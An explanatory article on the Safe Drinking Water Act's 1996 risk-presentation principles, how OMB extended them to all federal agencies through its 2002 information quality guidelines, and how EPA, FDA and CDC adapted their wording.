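# The Safe Drinking Water Act's risk-presentation principles in federal information quality guidelines

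## What the 1996 drinking water law requires of a risk estimate

The risk-presentation principles of the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA principles) are two paragraphs of United States law, 42 U.S.C. 300g-1(b)(3)(A) and (B), that Congress added in 1996. Paragraph A requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use the best available, peer-reviewed research and sound data when it regulates drinking water. Paragraph B requires EPA, when it issues a drinking water rule, to tell the public whom its estimates of harm cover, what the central estimate is, how high or low the risk might be, what remains uncertain, and which studies are relevant. In 2002, the White House Office of Management and Budget told the agencies it oversees to adopt or adapt both paragraphs for their own risk analyses, in its *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity*.

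### What EPA sets under the Act

Congress passed the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1974. It applies to public water systems, which are suppliers with at least fifteen connections or twenty-five regular users. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *The Safe Drinking Water Act* (2000), a print of the amended statute, defines a "contaminant" as any physical, chemical, biological or radiological substance or matter in water. A contaminant under this definition need not be harmful, so EPA has to decide which ones to limit.

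EPA sets limits on drinking water contaminants in two steps. It first sets a maximum contaminant level goal, the concentration at which no known or anticipated harm to health occurs, with an adequate margin of safety. This goal is not enforceable. EPA then sets the maximum contaminant level, which suppliers must meet at the tap, as close to the goal as the best available treatment allows, taking cost into account.

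For carcinogens, EPA had always set the goal at zero, on the principle that any exposure may trigger a tumor, as the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works explained in *Safe Drinking Water Amendments Act of 1995* (1995). Treatment plants cannot reach zero, so the enforceable limit reflects what treatment and testing equipment can achieve. It need not correspond to any particular size of risk, so a household cannot work out the risk from the limit alone. The committee's example was trihalomethanes, which form when chlorine reacts with organic matter. The limit then in force might have allowed an added lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, or one fatal cancer for every 10,000 people who drank water at the limit.

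### Why Congress added rules on science and presentation

The trouble began in 1986, when Congress, impatient with EPA for being years late with its permanent standards, amended the law to require EPA to regulate 83 named contaminants within three years and 25 more every three years after that. EPA already regulated 22 of the 83. Congress took the other 61 from notices in which EPA had asked for information because it did not yet know enough about how common or harmful these substances were.

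Local officials soon had reason to complain. Suppliers had to pay to test for some contaminants that hardly ever turned up in tap water. The standard for one substance included a 30,000-fold margin of safety because the evidence was so thin. Some limits cost tens of millions of dollars for each cancer case they prevented. George Voinovich, then governor of Ohio, complained to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that water experts were spending scarce resources on dangers that often did not exist. Meanwhile, EPA had no limit for *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that in 1993 made 400,000 people in Milwaukee ill and killed more than 100. The committee said the concern about the science was justified and that Congress was partly responsible.

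The pressure for change came mostly from governments and water suppliers. *Unique Pollution Control Politics* (Zarkin, 2014), a political history of the Act, describes a "cost coalition" of EPA, the states and the water industry, which wanted regulators to weigh health protection against the cost of compliance. Zarkin counted the witnesses at congressional hearings from 1991 to 1995 and found 26 from state governments, 18 from the water industry, 9 from EPA, 8 from environmental groups, and none from industries outside water. The coalition could draw on the ideas of William Ruckelshaus, a former head of EPA, who had argued in 1985 for "risk management", by which he meant spending effort on the largest risks, taking cost into account, and explaining both to the public. In 1993 EPA asked Congress to replace the 1986 quotas with a more scientific way of choosing contaminants. Senators of both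 parties took up these ideas, including Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, and Dirk Kempthorne, an Idaho Republican.

Zarkin argues that they succeeded because polluting companies had little at stake. Most of the bodies that the Act regulates are public or non-profit, so a senator could vote for cost-consciousness without seeming to do a favor for a chemical manufacturer. This explanation is plausible and fits the votes. The Senate passed its bill 99 to 0, and the House passed its own by voice vote. In the final House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on S. 1316, Safe Drinking Water Act Amendments of 1996* (1996), the floor manager, Thomas Bliley, reported that mayors, governors and local water officials called the bill a godsend. John Dingell, who led the opposition, objected to $725 million in lost funding and to a fund for local projects, but not to the science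 provisions. The House approved the final text by 392 to 30 (Voteview, *104th Congress > House > Vote 1265*), and it became law on 6 August 1996.

The law passed so easily that few members had any reason to argue over its wording, which makes that wording harder to interpret now. The most useful official explanation is a few paragraphs in the Senate committee's report, which predates the law by nine months and describes an earlier version of the bill.

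John Graham, a Harvard professor of risk analysis who later ran the OMB office that extended the principles to other agencies, also had a part in the amendments. In *Testimony of John D. Graham, Ph.D* (1999), he told senators that he had "worked closely" with Kempthorne on risk-based amendments to the Act. *Graham Signals Activist Agenda* (2002), published by the Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group that distrusted him, goes further and describes him as "closely involved in writing" the law. His involvement is hard to doubt, since both he and a critic report it. But neither account credits him with a particular clause, and Ruckelshaus and EPA had been promoting the underlying ideas for a decade. The evidence shows that he advised one of the bill's leading senators, not that he wrote the principles.

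### Paragraph A: the science EPA must use

Paragraph A applies only when EPA is "carrying out this section", meaning section 1412 of the Act, which governs drinking water standards, and only "to the degree that an Agency action is based on science".

Summaries often drop the second limit, which makes Paragraph A seem to require EPA to derive its whole decision from peer-reviewed studies. The limit confines the duty to the scientific part of a decision. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works explained that science properly informs the choice of contaminants, the setting of standards and the design of test methods. The committee did not intend the duty to cover decisions that science does not settle, such as how to divide grant money among the states or whether to pursue a certain type of violation. In the same report, it acknowledged that the value an EPA Administrator places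 on a rule's benefits is necessarily a subjective judgement.

Within those limits EPA must use two things:

- "the best available, peer-reviewed science", together with supporting studies that follow "sound and objective scientific practices";
- data from "accepted methods or best available methods", on condition that the reliability of the method and the nature of the decision justify using the data.

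"Best available" is a relative standard. EPA may use a poor study of a contaminant if it is the best one available, but may not pass over a better one. How reliable the data must be depends on the decision. A crude measurement might justify more monitoring of a chemical but be too weak to support a national limit. The committee also intended accepted methods to come first, with the best available method used only where no accepted one exists, but the enacted text joins the two with "or".

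### A small example: one chemical and 1,000 people

Paragraph B uses statistical terms that the Act never defines. To illustrate them, suppose a town of 1,000 people has a solvent in its water. A *risk estimate* is a figure for how likely the solvent is to cause harm, such as the number of extra cancers expected per 1,000 people over a lifetime of drinking the water. EPA's scientists do not know the true number. They have some animal studies, which give different estimates under different models, and they judge the possibilities as follows.

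| Extra cancers per 1,000 people | Probability that this is the true risk | Probability that the true risk is this or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 16% | 96% |
| 50 | 4% | 100% |

The table is a *distribution*: a list of possible values with a probability for each. Several single figures can stand in for it.

The *median* is the middle value, with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. Here it is 1. The *mean* weights each value by its probability and adds up the results, which gives (0 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.40) + (2 × 0.20) + (10 × 0.16) + (50 × 0.04) = 4.4. Statisticians also call this the expected value, although nobody in the example thinks the true risk is 4.4. The mean is more than four times the median because of the 4% chance of 50 cancers, which contributes 2.0 of the 4.4.

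A *percentile* marks a position in the distribution. The 95th percentile here is 10, the lowest value that the true risk has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. The 5th percentile is 0, which would mean the solvent is harmless. Analysts often use such percentiles as *upper and lower bounds*, but the true risk can fall outside them, and in this town it could still be 50.

All of the spread in the table is *uncertainty*, or lack of knowledge, which better studies could reduce. *Variability* is the actual difference in risk from person to person, and it would remain even if a perfect study put the town's average risk at exactly 1 in 1,000. Suppose that 100 residents break the solvent down slowly and face a risk of 1 in 200, while the other 900 face 1 in 1,800. Each group can expect half a cancer case and the town can expect one, so the average is correct even though no resident faces that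 risk. Further research would identify the vulnerable residents more precisely, but it would not lower their risk.

### Paragraph B: the five disclosures

Paragraph B consists of two sentences, and the first has the wider reach. Whenever EPA carries out section 1412, its presentation of information on public health effects must be "comprehensive, informative, and understandable". No qualifier softens this. The second sentence contains the five disclosures, which EPA must "specify, to the extent practicable" in a public document "in support of a regulation":

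1. "each population addressed by any estimate of public health effects";
2. "the expected risk or central estimate of risk for the specific populations";
3. "each appropriate upper-bound or lower-bound estimate of risk";
4. each significant uncertainty that the assessment identified, and studies that would help to resolve it;
5. the peer-reviewed studies "known to the Administrator" that support an estimate, bear directly on it or fail to support it, and the method for reconciling inconsistent data.

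The five disclosures are required only "in support of a regulation," which narrows the duty considerably. Under the same section, EPA also publishes lists of contaminants it may regulate later, decisions not to regulate, and health advisories, which the statute expressly distinguishes from regulations. All of these must meet the general requirement of clarity, but they need not include the five disclosures.

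The Act does not define "to the extent practicable" either. In its ordinary meaning, the phrase excuses EPA from producing a number that the data cannot support. With only one small animal study, for example, EPA might have an upper bound but no credible central estimate. The phrase does not excuse EPA from presenting a figure it already has. The committee's report repeats the phrase without defining it, but adds that the purpose of giving uncertainties and other possible estimates is to let the public see a rule in the wider context of health risks.

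The first two disclosures are linked because EPA must give a central figure for the populations it has named. In the invented town, a single average would therefore not be enough if EPA had also estimated the risk to the slow metabolizers. The statute allows "the expected risk *or* central estimate". In statistics the expected risk is the mean, 4.4. A central estimate might be the median, 1, or some other middle value, and analysts still disagree about which statistic best fits the term. The word "or" lets EPA choose, even when, as here, one permissible figure is more than four times the other.

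EPA must report "each appropriate" bound, so it has to judge which bounds are informative. The "or" in "upper-bound or lower-bound" means that an upper bound alone may sometimes be enough. For the town, EPA could report 10, 50, or both. It might also reasonably decide to report a lower bound of zero, because residents would learn from it that the solvent may be harmless. Summarizing the requirement as "upper and lower bounds" makes it stricter than it is.

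The last two disclosures concern the evidence behind the numbers. The fourth requires EPA to say what it does not know and what research would help, such as a study of factory workers who have handled the solvent for decades. The fifth requires EPA to cite peer-reviewed studies that went against its estimate and to explain how it dealt with the conflict. This clause covers only studies "known to the Administrator," so it creates no explicit duty to look for contrary results, and it does not cover unpublished work.

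These requirements do not determine how strict a limit should be. A separate provision, paragraph C, covers the comparison of costs and benefits. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works stated that it did not mean to alter the scientific judgements behind EPA's risk assessment guidelines; it wanted the agency to explain the alternative readings of the evidence better. The goal for each contaminant still has to include a margin of safety. EPA could report a median risk of 1 in 1,000 for the solvent, add that the chemical might well be harmless, and still set the goal at zero.

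## How OMB extended the drinking water standard to all agencies

The SDWA principles Congress wrote in 1996 bound only EPA, and only in its work on drinking water standards. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and reviews draft regulations, extended them to the rest of the executive branch between September 2001 and February 2002. It acted under the Information Quality Act of 2000, which does not mention drinking water or risk.

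### A law that left "objectivity" undefined

The Information Quality Act, section 515 of a spending law for fiscal year 2001, required OMB to issue guidelines by 30 September 2001 for ensuring the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information that federal agencies disseminate. Each agency then had a year to issue its own guidelines. Agencies also had to set up a procedure for affected people to get wrong information corrected, and to report the complaints to OMB.

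Jo Ann Emerson, a Missouri Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, added the section at the last moment, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Background on Data Quality Guidelines*. Congress held no hearings or floor debate on it. Two years earlier, a House committee report had asked OMB for much the same thing, and OMB had not acted. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, a group sympathetic to industry, and its allies then persuaded Emerson to turn the request into law.

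The Center for Effective Government opposed the law, so its account of the lobbying comes from one side. Whatever the motives were, the lack of hearings left almost no record of what Congress meant by "objectivity", so OMB had to define it. OMB eventually used the SDWA principles as part of its definition.

### Graham's recommendation of September 2001

John Graham, by then head of OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), first pressed the principles on other agencies through a separate power, the review of regulations. A 1993 executive order requires agencies to send significant draft rules to OIRA before publishing them, and OIRA can send a rule back. On 20 September 2001, Graham explained in *Presidential Review of Agency Rulemaking by OIRA* (2001) how his office would use this power. In a short passage on risk assessment, he quoted most of Paragraphs A and B and recommended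 that each agency "consider adopting or adapting" them.

The wording was mild, but Graham wrote that OIRA would check whether an agency had done an adequate risk assessment and might return a rule if its supporting analysis was poor. OIRA had returned two rules since June, both because of analytical problems.

The memorandum offers "a measure of deference" to analyses that have gone through independent peer review, but not for following the SDWA principles. The Center for Effective Government later wrongly claimed that Graham had promised a more favorable review to proposals that used the drinking water methods.

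OMB published its information quality guidelines on 28 September, eight days after the memorandum. It treated most of the text as final but asked for further comment on the requirement that influential results be "capable of being substantially reproduced" and on the related definition of "influential". The guidelines did not yet require agencies to use the SDWA principles.

### From "consider" to "shall"

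OMB included the order in the next version of its guidelines, which Graham signed on 21 December 2001 and OMB published on 3 January 2002, the day it took effect. The printed text had so many errors that OMB corrected it on 5 February and reprinted the whole document on 22 February, which is why lawyers cite the later date.

A new paragraph, V.3.b.ii.C, required agencies analyzing "risks to human health, safety and the environment" to "either adopt or adapt" the principles that Congress applied to drinking water, so an agency could no longer consider the principles and decide against them.

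In the preamble, the Office of Management and Budget wrote that it had added the standards "as suggested in several comments", without naming the commenters or giving their reasons. Those comments cannot fully explain the addition, because Graham had recommended the same provisions three months earlier in nearly the same words. The Center for Effective Government concluded that he had "seized the opportunity" to have agencies formally adopt principles he already favored. The dates support this conclusion, though the commenters may well have wanted the same thing.

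OMB had not asked the public about risk assessment in September 2001, so people who disliked extending the drinking water standard to all agencies had little reason to comment. They could do so later in 2002, when each agency had to publish its own draft guidelines for public comment.

### What OMB changed when it quoted the law

OMB's preamble quotes Paragraph B with several alterations. It marks most of them with square brackets but omits a few phrases without an ellipsis. The table compares the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations* with OMB's version.

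| | The statute | OMB's quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | "the Administrator" of EPA | "the agency" |
| When it applies | "In carrying out this section" | left out |
| What the agency must present clearly | "information on public health effects" | "information [risk] effects" |
| What the estimates are of | "public health effects" | "[applicable risk effects]" |
| Which rules trigger the five disclosures | "a regulation promulgated under this section" | "a regulation" |

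Replacing "public health" with "[risk]" makes the largest difference. Public health effects are illnesses and deaths among people, but "risk effects" can also cover a train derailment or the loss of a fish population. With the references to "this section" also removed, a duty that arose when EPA limited a chemical in tap water reads like a general rule for regulators.

Graham's September memorandum has the same "[risk]" and the same omissions, so the alteration predates the comments that OMB credited for the new paragraph. OMB introduced the quotation as a standard that Congress had adopted under the Safe Drinking Water Act, and it gave the citation. *Updated Principles for Risk Analysis* (Dudley and Hays 2007), which restated the standard for OMB and the White House science office, put "public health effects" back into the general duty of clarity that binds EPA. It presented the bracketed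 list of disclosures as OMB's adaptation.

The brackets in OMB's quotation of the principles matter less legally than they seem to, because they appear only in the preamble. Paragraph V.3.b.ii.C cites the statute and applies it to health, safety and environmental risk without reproducing the principles. An agency that chose to "adopt" the principles would therefore start from the statute's wording, which fits drinking water, and would have to work out what "public health effects" meant in an analysis of bridge failures. OMB's altered quotation shows how it expected agencies to adapt that wording.

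The Office of Management and Budget kept some of the Safe Drinking Water Act's wording unchanged, including "the expected risk or central estimate" and "to the extent practicable". It defined ten terms in the guidelines, including "quality" and "reproducibility", but neither of these phrases.

### Which analyses the clause covers

Clause V.3.b.ii.C is part of the definition of "objectivity", which is item 3 in Part V of the guidelines, the definitions section. Item 3.a covers whether an agency presents information in an accurate, clear, complete and unbiased way, and item 3.b covers whether the information itself is accurate and reliable. Subparagraph ii of 3.b sets stricter standards for "influential scientific, financial, or statistical information". It has three parts, of which A and B concern the reproducibility of data and of analytic results, and C is the last.

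This is an odd place for Paragraph B, which is mostly about presentation. The position also limits Paragraph C to influential information, because C belongs to a subparagraph on that subject. Graham confirmed in June 2002 that OMB read C this way, although C does not itself contain the word "influential" and the preamble can give the impression that it covers every risk analysis an agency disseminates.

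OMB calls information influential when an agency "can reasonably determine" that releasing it will have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private sector decisions. OMB narrowed the definition after commenters complained that the September version forced agencies to speculate. It also let each agency define the term to suit its own work, so an agency has considerable control over how many of its risk analyses must follow the principles.

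A document can become influential after its first release. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave the example of two agencies that release five peer-reviewed studies without expecting them to have much effect. Two or three years later, one of the agencies relies on them for a far-reaching regulation. The agency disseminates the studies again by citing them in its proposal, so it must now check them against the stricter standards. OMB wrote the example to explain reproducibility, but the reasoning applies equally to risk estimates. The SDWA principles might not apply to an estimate in an obscure technical report until an agency bases a policy on it.

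The guidelines cover information that an agency presents as its own view or uses to support its position. They exclude anything the agency clearly labels as someone's opinion. This exclusion is relevant to the later discussion of expert forecasts.

### What "adapt" allowed, and when agencies could waive the standards

The Office of Management and Budget said it chose the word "adapt" so that agencies could fit the principles to different kinds of risk assessment. This matches its stated general aim of avoiding "one-size-fits-all" rules and its view that agencies should weigh the benefits of higher quality against the cost of achieving it.

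The sentence supports adapting the principles to a different kind of risk. An agency that studies wetlands, for instance, could replace "population" with a term that covers an ecosystem. The sentence less clearly permits an agency to drop a disclosure merely because it is inconvenient. But OMB set no minimum that an adapted version had to keep, and the February text did not require agencies to explain their changes.

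Other commenters worried that the new standards for peer review and reproducibility would delay health information that doctors and patients needed quickly. OMB responded by adding two sentences to the same paragraph. The first requires agencies that disseminate vital health and medical information to interpret those standards in a way that does not delay the information. The second allows any agency to temporarily waive information quality standards in urgent situations, such as "imminent threats to public health or homeland security".

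The waiver is temporary, and an agency can use it only "in accordance with the latitude specified in agency-specific guidelines", so the agency has to provide for it in advance. During an outbreak, a health agency with such a provision could publish an early estimate of the death rate before working out proper bounds, but the waiver would not excuse it from supplying them after the emergency.

### The memorandum of June 2002

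Agencies had published their draft guidelines by the spring of 2002, and OMB was not satisfied with how they had handled the SDWA principles. *Agency Draft Information Quality Guidelines* (Graham, 2002), a review dated 10 June, reported that some agencies had discussed the principles, some had done so only in a limited context, and others had left them out.

He then set a stricter requirement than the February text. Any agency likely to use or disseminate influential risk analysis had to either state clearly that it was adopting the standards or "justify in what ways and for what kinds of information" it was adapting them.

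Graham also addressed the phrase "in support of a regulation", a limit that remained in OMB's quotation of the Act. Read literally, it would exempt risk assessments in public warnings or reports from the five disclosures. Graham praised the Food and Drug Administration for applying the standards to any risk assessment document it made public, whether or not it related to a rulemaking, and called this "the proper approach".

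This large extension rests on a few lines in a memorandum. Graham's reasoning is clear from another part of the review, where he pointed out that an agency may release a risk assessment well before it proposes a rule, and that the assessment "may have impacts beyond the scope of the rulemaking". Companies and consumers may act on an official estimate of danger even if no regulation follows. OMB did not apply his reading consistently. In 2007, Dudley and Hays again quoted the disclosures with the words "in support of a regulation" and added nothing about other documents.

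In the June review, Graham also told agencies to state each quality standard as a goal they intended to meet, because otherwise the public would have no benchmark to complain against. Someone who thought an influential assessment lacked a usable central estimate could then ask the agency to correct it, but would bear the burden of proof. If the agency refused, that person could appeal within the agency, and the office that issued the document was not supposed to decide both the complaint and the appeal.

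OMB finished reviewing the agencies' final drafts that autumn, and the guidelines took effect on 1 October 2002. Three days later, Graham (2002), in *Executive Branch Implementation of the Information Quality Law*, asked agencies to send OMB copies of certain complaints, including those alleging that influential information had breached the guidelines, within seven days of accepting them for a formal reply. Almost every agency had exercised its option to change the text. The Center for Effective Government's *Agencies Finalize Data Quality Guidelines* reported that all of them had chosen to "adapt" rather than "adopt" it.

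### Did OMB have the authority?

Congress wrote the SDWA principles for one section of one statute. Other laws use different terms for how agencies should assess danger and how cautious they should be. The Information Quality Act does not explicitly authorize OMB to apply one law's criteria under the others.

The Center for Effective Government argued that the drinking water provisions might not suit every risk the government deals with, and that an agency's methods depend first on the duties Congress has given it. Some people who commented on EPA's draft told EPA that neither the Information Quality Act nor OMB could override the agency's statutory mission to protect health and the environment. Others argued that the guidelines were rules EPA had to follow.

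OMB did not give a full legal defense in its preamble. It described Paragraphs A and B as a "basic standard of quality" that Congress had adopted, and relied on the word "adapt" to deal with differences between agencies. The 2007 memorandum was more direct. In it, Dudley and Hays repeated a 1995 principle that agencies should apply OMB's risk principles "in the context of statutory policies and requirements". The memorandum was a retreat from a more detailed bulletin on risk assessment that OMB had proposed in 2006. OMB dropped the bulletin after the National Academy of Sciences advised it to set general principles and let agencies write the technical guidance.

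EPA gave a fuller answer in its 2002 guidelines, which were still in circulation eighteen years later (EPA, 2020). It noted that section 515 calls for "guidelines" and said it saw no sign that Congress had meant them to be binding rules. It added that the guidelines do not alter existing legal requirements, and promised to follow its version of the principles only so far as they were "consistent with Agency statutes and existing legislative regulations". For example, if the Food Quality Protection Act, a pesticide law, requires a particular way of assessing risk, EPA follows that law.

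These answers address the most serious part of the objection, which is that OMB would be rewriting the law if the clause displaced a statute. Neither OMB nor EPA claimed that it did. The case for OMB is stronger where an agency's own statute has no provision on how to present risk. Congress had told OMB to issue guidance on objectivity without defining the term, so it was reasonable for OMB to use a definition that Congress had already applied to one kind of risk. The legislative record contains too little to show that Congress wanted that definition used everywhere.

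Agencies also have less freedom to ignore the principles than the word "nonbinding" may suggest. In the June review, Graham told agencies not to imply that they could disregard their own guidelines, which he regarded as government-wide policy. He also warned that their disclaimers about court review might not hold up in litigation. Even if no outsider can sue an agency for ignoring the principles, the agency may have to explain itself to OMB, and for most agencies this supervision gives the clause its force.

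### Whether the 2002 text is still in force

OMB built on its 2002 guidelines in 2019, when it issued memorandum M-19-15. The memorandum told agencies to update their information quality procedures, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Under President Biden, OMB's *Information Policy* page still listed the 22 February 2002 version of the guidelines.

The most recent evidence that OMB's guidelines remain in effect is the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which the House passed on 24 February 2026. The bill would require OMB to "update the guidelines issued under the Information Quality Act", which the House would be unlikely to ask for if the guidelines had lapsed. The Senate received the bill on 25 February, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *H.R. 6329*, showed no later action.

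Paragraph V.3.b.ii.C most likely still applies in late 2026 as OMB wrote it in 2002. Even if the bill had become law in March 2026, OMB would have had until March 2027 to revise its guidelines, and agencies would have had another year after that, though OMB could have acted sooner on its own initiative.

It is less clear whether any agency has revised its own version since the start of 2025. The May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science" gave agencies a reason to revisit their science policies, and an agency can amend its guidelines without waiting for OMB. Anyone who needs a particular agency's rule should therefore check its current text.

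The House bill does not mention the Safe Drinking Water Act. It would have agencies rely on the "best reasonably available" information that is "fit-for-purpose", and it focuses on information that agencies use to support rules and guidance. If it became law, OMB would have to decide whether to keep the SDWA principles in the updated guidelines, and whether they should still apply to risk assessments that do not lead to a rule or guidance.

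## How agencies changed the wording to fit their own work

OMB expected agencies to adopt the SDWA principles in their 2002 guidelines or justify any changes, and most agencies changed the wording. EPA, which had worked with the principles since 1996, gave reasons and examples for four changes.

### EPA's text beside the statute

EPA kept the statute's wording for risk assessments under the Safe Drinking Water Act, but wrote an adapted version for influential risk assessments in its other programs, such as pesticides, industrial chemicals and hazardous waste. EPA can therefore assess the same weedkiller under the statute's wording when it limits the chemical in tap water and under the adapted version when it decides whether farmers may spray it.

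| | The statute | EPA's version for other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to other laws | no provision | applies only where "consistent with Agency statutes and existing legislative regulations" |
| "To the extent practicable" | limits the five disclosures | limits everything, including Paragraph A |
| Peer review | "the best available, peer-reviewed science" | the best available science, "including, when available, peer reviewed science" |
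| What the estimate is about | populations | populations or, for ecological risk, "assessment endpoints" |
| Which documents need the five disclosures | those "in support of a regulation" | any document EPA makes public |

EPA explained every change in the table except the one in the bottom row, which broadens the agency's duty. Under EPA's version, an influential assessment must include the five disclosures even if no regulation accompanies it. Graham had asked agencies to do this in June 2002.

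The statute's duty to present risks clearly is unqualified, but EPA made it conditional too by moving "to the extent practicable" to the top of the passage. EPA wrote that Paragraph B already had this flexibility, but in the statute the phrase applies only to the five disclosures.

### Why EPA put other laws first

EPA had already published a series of policy papers on how it would assess pesticides under the Food Quality Protection Act. The clause on consistency with other laws let EPA staff keep following those papers without checking whether each one matched the drinking water wording.

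In its explanation, EPA also said that endocrine disruption (interference with hormones), bioengineered organisms and genomics might require changes to the usual methods of risk assessment, though not a "radical departure" from the principles. This allowance for new subjects goes further than the clause itself, which mentions only statutes and regulations.

### Why EPA made Paragraph A conditional

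Some of EPA's evidence comes from incident reports rather than studies. Companies must tell EPA about incidents that may reveal a problem with a pesticide or chemical, and other people send in reports voluntarily. EPA conceded that such reports may not count as data from "accepted" or "best available" methods, but it had relied on them in important decisions. They helped EPA conclude that people living in treated homes could be exposed to two termite poisons, chlordane and heptachlor. Reports of dead birds were an important part of its reassessment of the pesticide phorate, as were reports of dead fish in its reassessment of terbufos.

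In other cases EPA has too little time to gather good data. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it granted an emergency exemption so that workers could decontaminate a Senate office building with a pesticide that it had not registered for any such use. The urgency limited both the scientific review and the risk assessment. EPA regularly faces a milder version of this problem, because companies send it more than 1,000 notices of new industrial chemicals a year and it generally has 90 days to review each. Not all of these reviews include an influential risk assessment, but the principles would apply to those that do.

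EPA's remaining reason was to spare itself and the companies it regulates the cost of generating "significant additional data" when a simpler assessment would lead to the same decision. For instance, it sometimes estimates a chemical's effects from data on structurally similar chemicals instead of ordering new tests.

The cost argument relies on the broadest reading of "practicable." In the anthrax case, EPA could not have obtained better evidence in time, but when it declines to order new tests, it could obtain better evidence and judges it not worth the expense. The same qualifier applies to the five disclosures, so on this reading EPA could omit a central estimate because it would cost too much to calculate, even if the data would support one. EPA did say that the effort put into an assessment should match what the decision requires, so this excuse is weaker for a costly or controversial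 rule.

### Peer review "when available"

A company that wants to sell a pesticide must submit safety studies to EPA. The laboratory must follow EPA's test guidelines and its Good Laboratory Practice regulations, which govern how studies are conducted and recorded, and EPA's scientists then check the work. The law does not require outside peer review, and many of the studies contain confidential business information. Under a strict reading of the Safe Drinking Water Act's wording, these studies could count only as support for published research, even though pesticide regulation depends on them.

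EPA therefore promised to use peer-reviewed science when it was available and to consider other relevant information alongside it, as part of a "weight-of-evidence" approach. A well-developed, peer-reviewed study would generally count for more than a weaker, unreviewed one. If an assessment used unreviewed raw monitoring data, the assessment's reviewers would consider whether the data were good enough.

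EPA's draft had called for peer-reviewed science "as appropriate", and commenters asked why EPA had qualified the requirement. EPA agreed that the phrase was unclear and replaced it with "when available". The new wording gives EPA less discretion because it replaces a matter of opinion with a fact that a critic can prove by producing a peer-reviewed study.

### Ecological risk without a population

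The statute's word "population" suits people who drink water from the same supply. EPA also assesses damage to wildlife and habitats, and a habitat such as a wetland is not a population.

For ecological risk, EPA therefore substituted the term "assessment endpoint", which its scientists already used. An endpoint combines something worth protecting with the characteristic of it that matters. Examples are the abundance of piping plovers (a shorebird), the number of invertebrate species on a lake bed, and the functioning of a wetland. EPA then gives the central estimate for the endpoint.

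Of the four changes EPA explained, this one best fits OMB's aim of adapting the principles to different kinds of risk, because EPA changed what is estimated but kept all the disclosures.

### Screening assessments with no central estimate

EPA often assesses a risk in stages. It begins with a screening assessment, which uses cautious assumptions to find out whether there could be a problem. If EPA finds no cause for concern even with those assumptions, it can stop. Otherwise, it collects more data and refines the estimate.

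In its response to public comments, EPA said that screening assessments "may not result in 'central estimates' of risk or upper and lower-bounds". It still considered them useful, for example in approving a new use of a pesticide or deciding whether to clean up very low levels of waste.

Suppose a company wants to sell an insecticide for use on a new crop. EPA's staff assume that every farmer applies the maximum dose, that none of it breaks down before harvest, and that people eat unusually large amounts of the crop. Even then, the estimated exposure is one-hundredth of the level that would worry them. The staff can't get a mean or median from this calculation, or call its result a 95th percentile, because they haven't estimated how likely different exposures are.

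The exception makes sense when screening shows no cause for concern, because a central estimate would probably be even lower and would not change the decision. It would be much harder to defend if EPA restricted a product based only on a screening figure, because readers could not tell how much the figure overstated the risk. EPA's description of the process calls for a more refined assessment at that point.

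The statement about central estimates is also less authoritative than the rest of the text because it appears in an appendix that EPA archived in September 2020 as historical context. In the main guidelines, EPA defends screening in more general terms and accepts that the information required by Paragraph B "may not be available in every instance".

### What the public asked EPA to do

People who commented on EPA's draft disagreed about whether the agency should use the drinking water principles. Some wanted EPA to adopt them as written for health, safety and environmental risks. Others preferred that EPA adapt them, because parts of the principles, such as the central estimate for specific populations, might not suit every assessment. A third group opposed both options, arguing that Congress had limited the principles to drinking water.

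A few commenters also objected to having one standard for influential risk assessments and another for the rest, and wanted EPA to treat them all as influential. Some asked EPA to identify and resolve any conflicts between the principles and its existing policies.

EPA found "no obvious consensus" and kept its decision to adapt the principles, citing the variety of its statutes and assessments. It kept the central estimate, though some commenters doubted its usefulness, and addressed their concern with the words "to the extent practicable". This wording still normally requires a central estimate and leaves EPA to explain any omission.

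EPA also argued more generally that it needed flexibility because most environmental statutes oblige it to prevent harm, often when data are sparse and experts disagree about the assumptions. It wrote that waiting for better data can itself cause "substantial harm". This is a good argument for acting on weak evidence but not for leaving out the uncertainties, which matter more to readers when the evidence is weak.

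### FDA and CDC: one text for numbers, another for judgement

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adapted only Paragraph A in its department-wide guidelines and left further detail to its agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote one text for quantitative risk assessments and a shorter one for other kinds. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used nearly the same texts in guidelines it shares with the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), which studies the health effects of hazardous waste. Much of CDC's section matches FDA's word for word, including the phrase "the areas we regulate", which describes FDA's work better than CDC's.

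For quantitative assessments, both agencies kept the principle of disclosing the populations, the central estimate, the bounds and the uncertainties "to the extent practicable". Neither limited the disclosures to documents that support a regulation, which was the feature of FDA's draft that Graham had praised. Both softened the peer-review provision to "when available", as EPA did.

FDA and CDC also rewrote the disclosure about studies, which in the statute covers only peer-reviewed work. They promised to list additional studies they had not used, whether or not these agreed with the assessment, and to explain why they had not used them. This version is more useful in that it covers unreviewed studies and requires a reason for excluding each one. But CDC dropped the duty to explain how it reconciled inconsistent data, while FDA moved that duty to the item on upper and lower bounds.

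The shorter text contains only Paragraph A and the general duty to be clear, without the five disclosures. CDC uses it where its work is "essentially qualitative" and rests on experts' judgement of the available data. FDA uses it for regulations that are not suited to quantitative assessment and for decisions to approve products such as drugs.

FDA's case for the shorter text is reasonable for some regulations. Its examples included rules on electronic product labels and on how often manufacturers must report adverse events, where a numerical risk estimate may have little purpose. Its case is weaker for product approvals. FDA explained that formal peer review is rare because companies conduct the studies and keep most of the data confidential. That is a reason to soften the peer-review requirement, but it does not explain omitting the affected population, the central estimate and the bounds.

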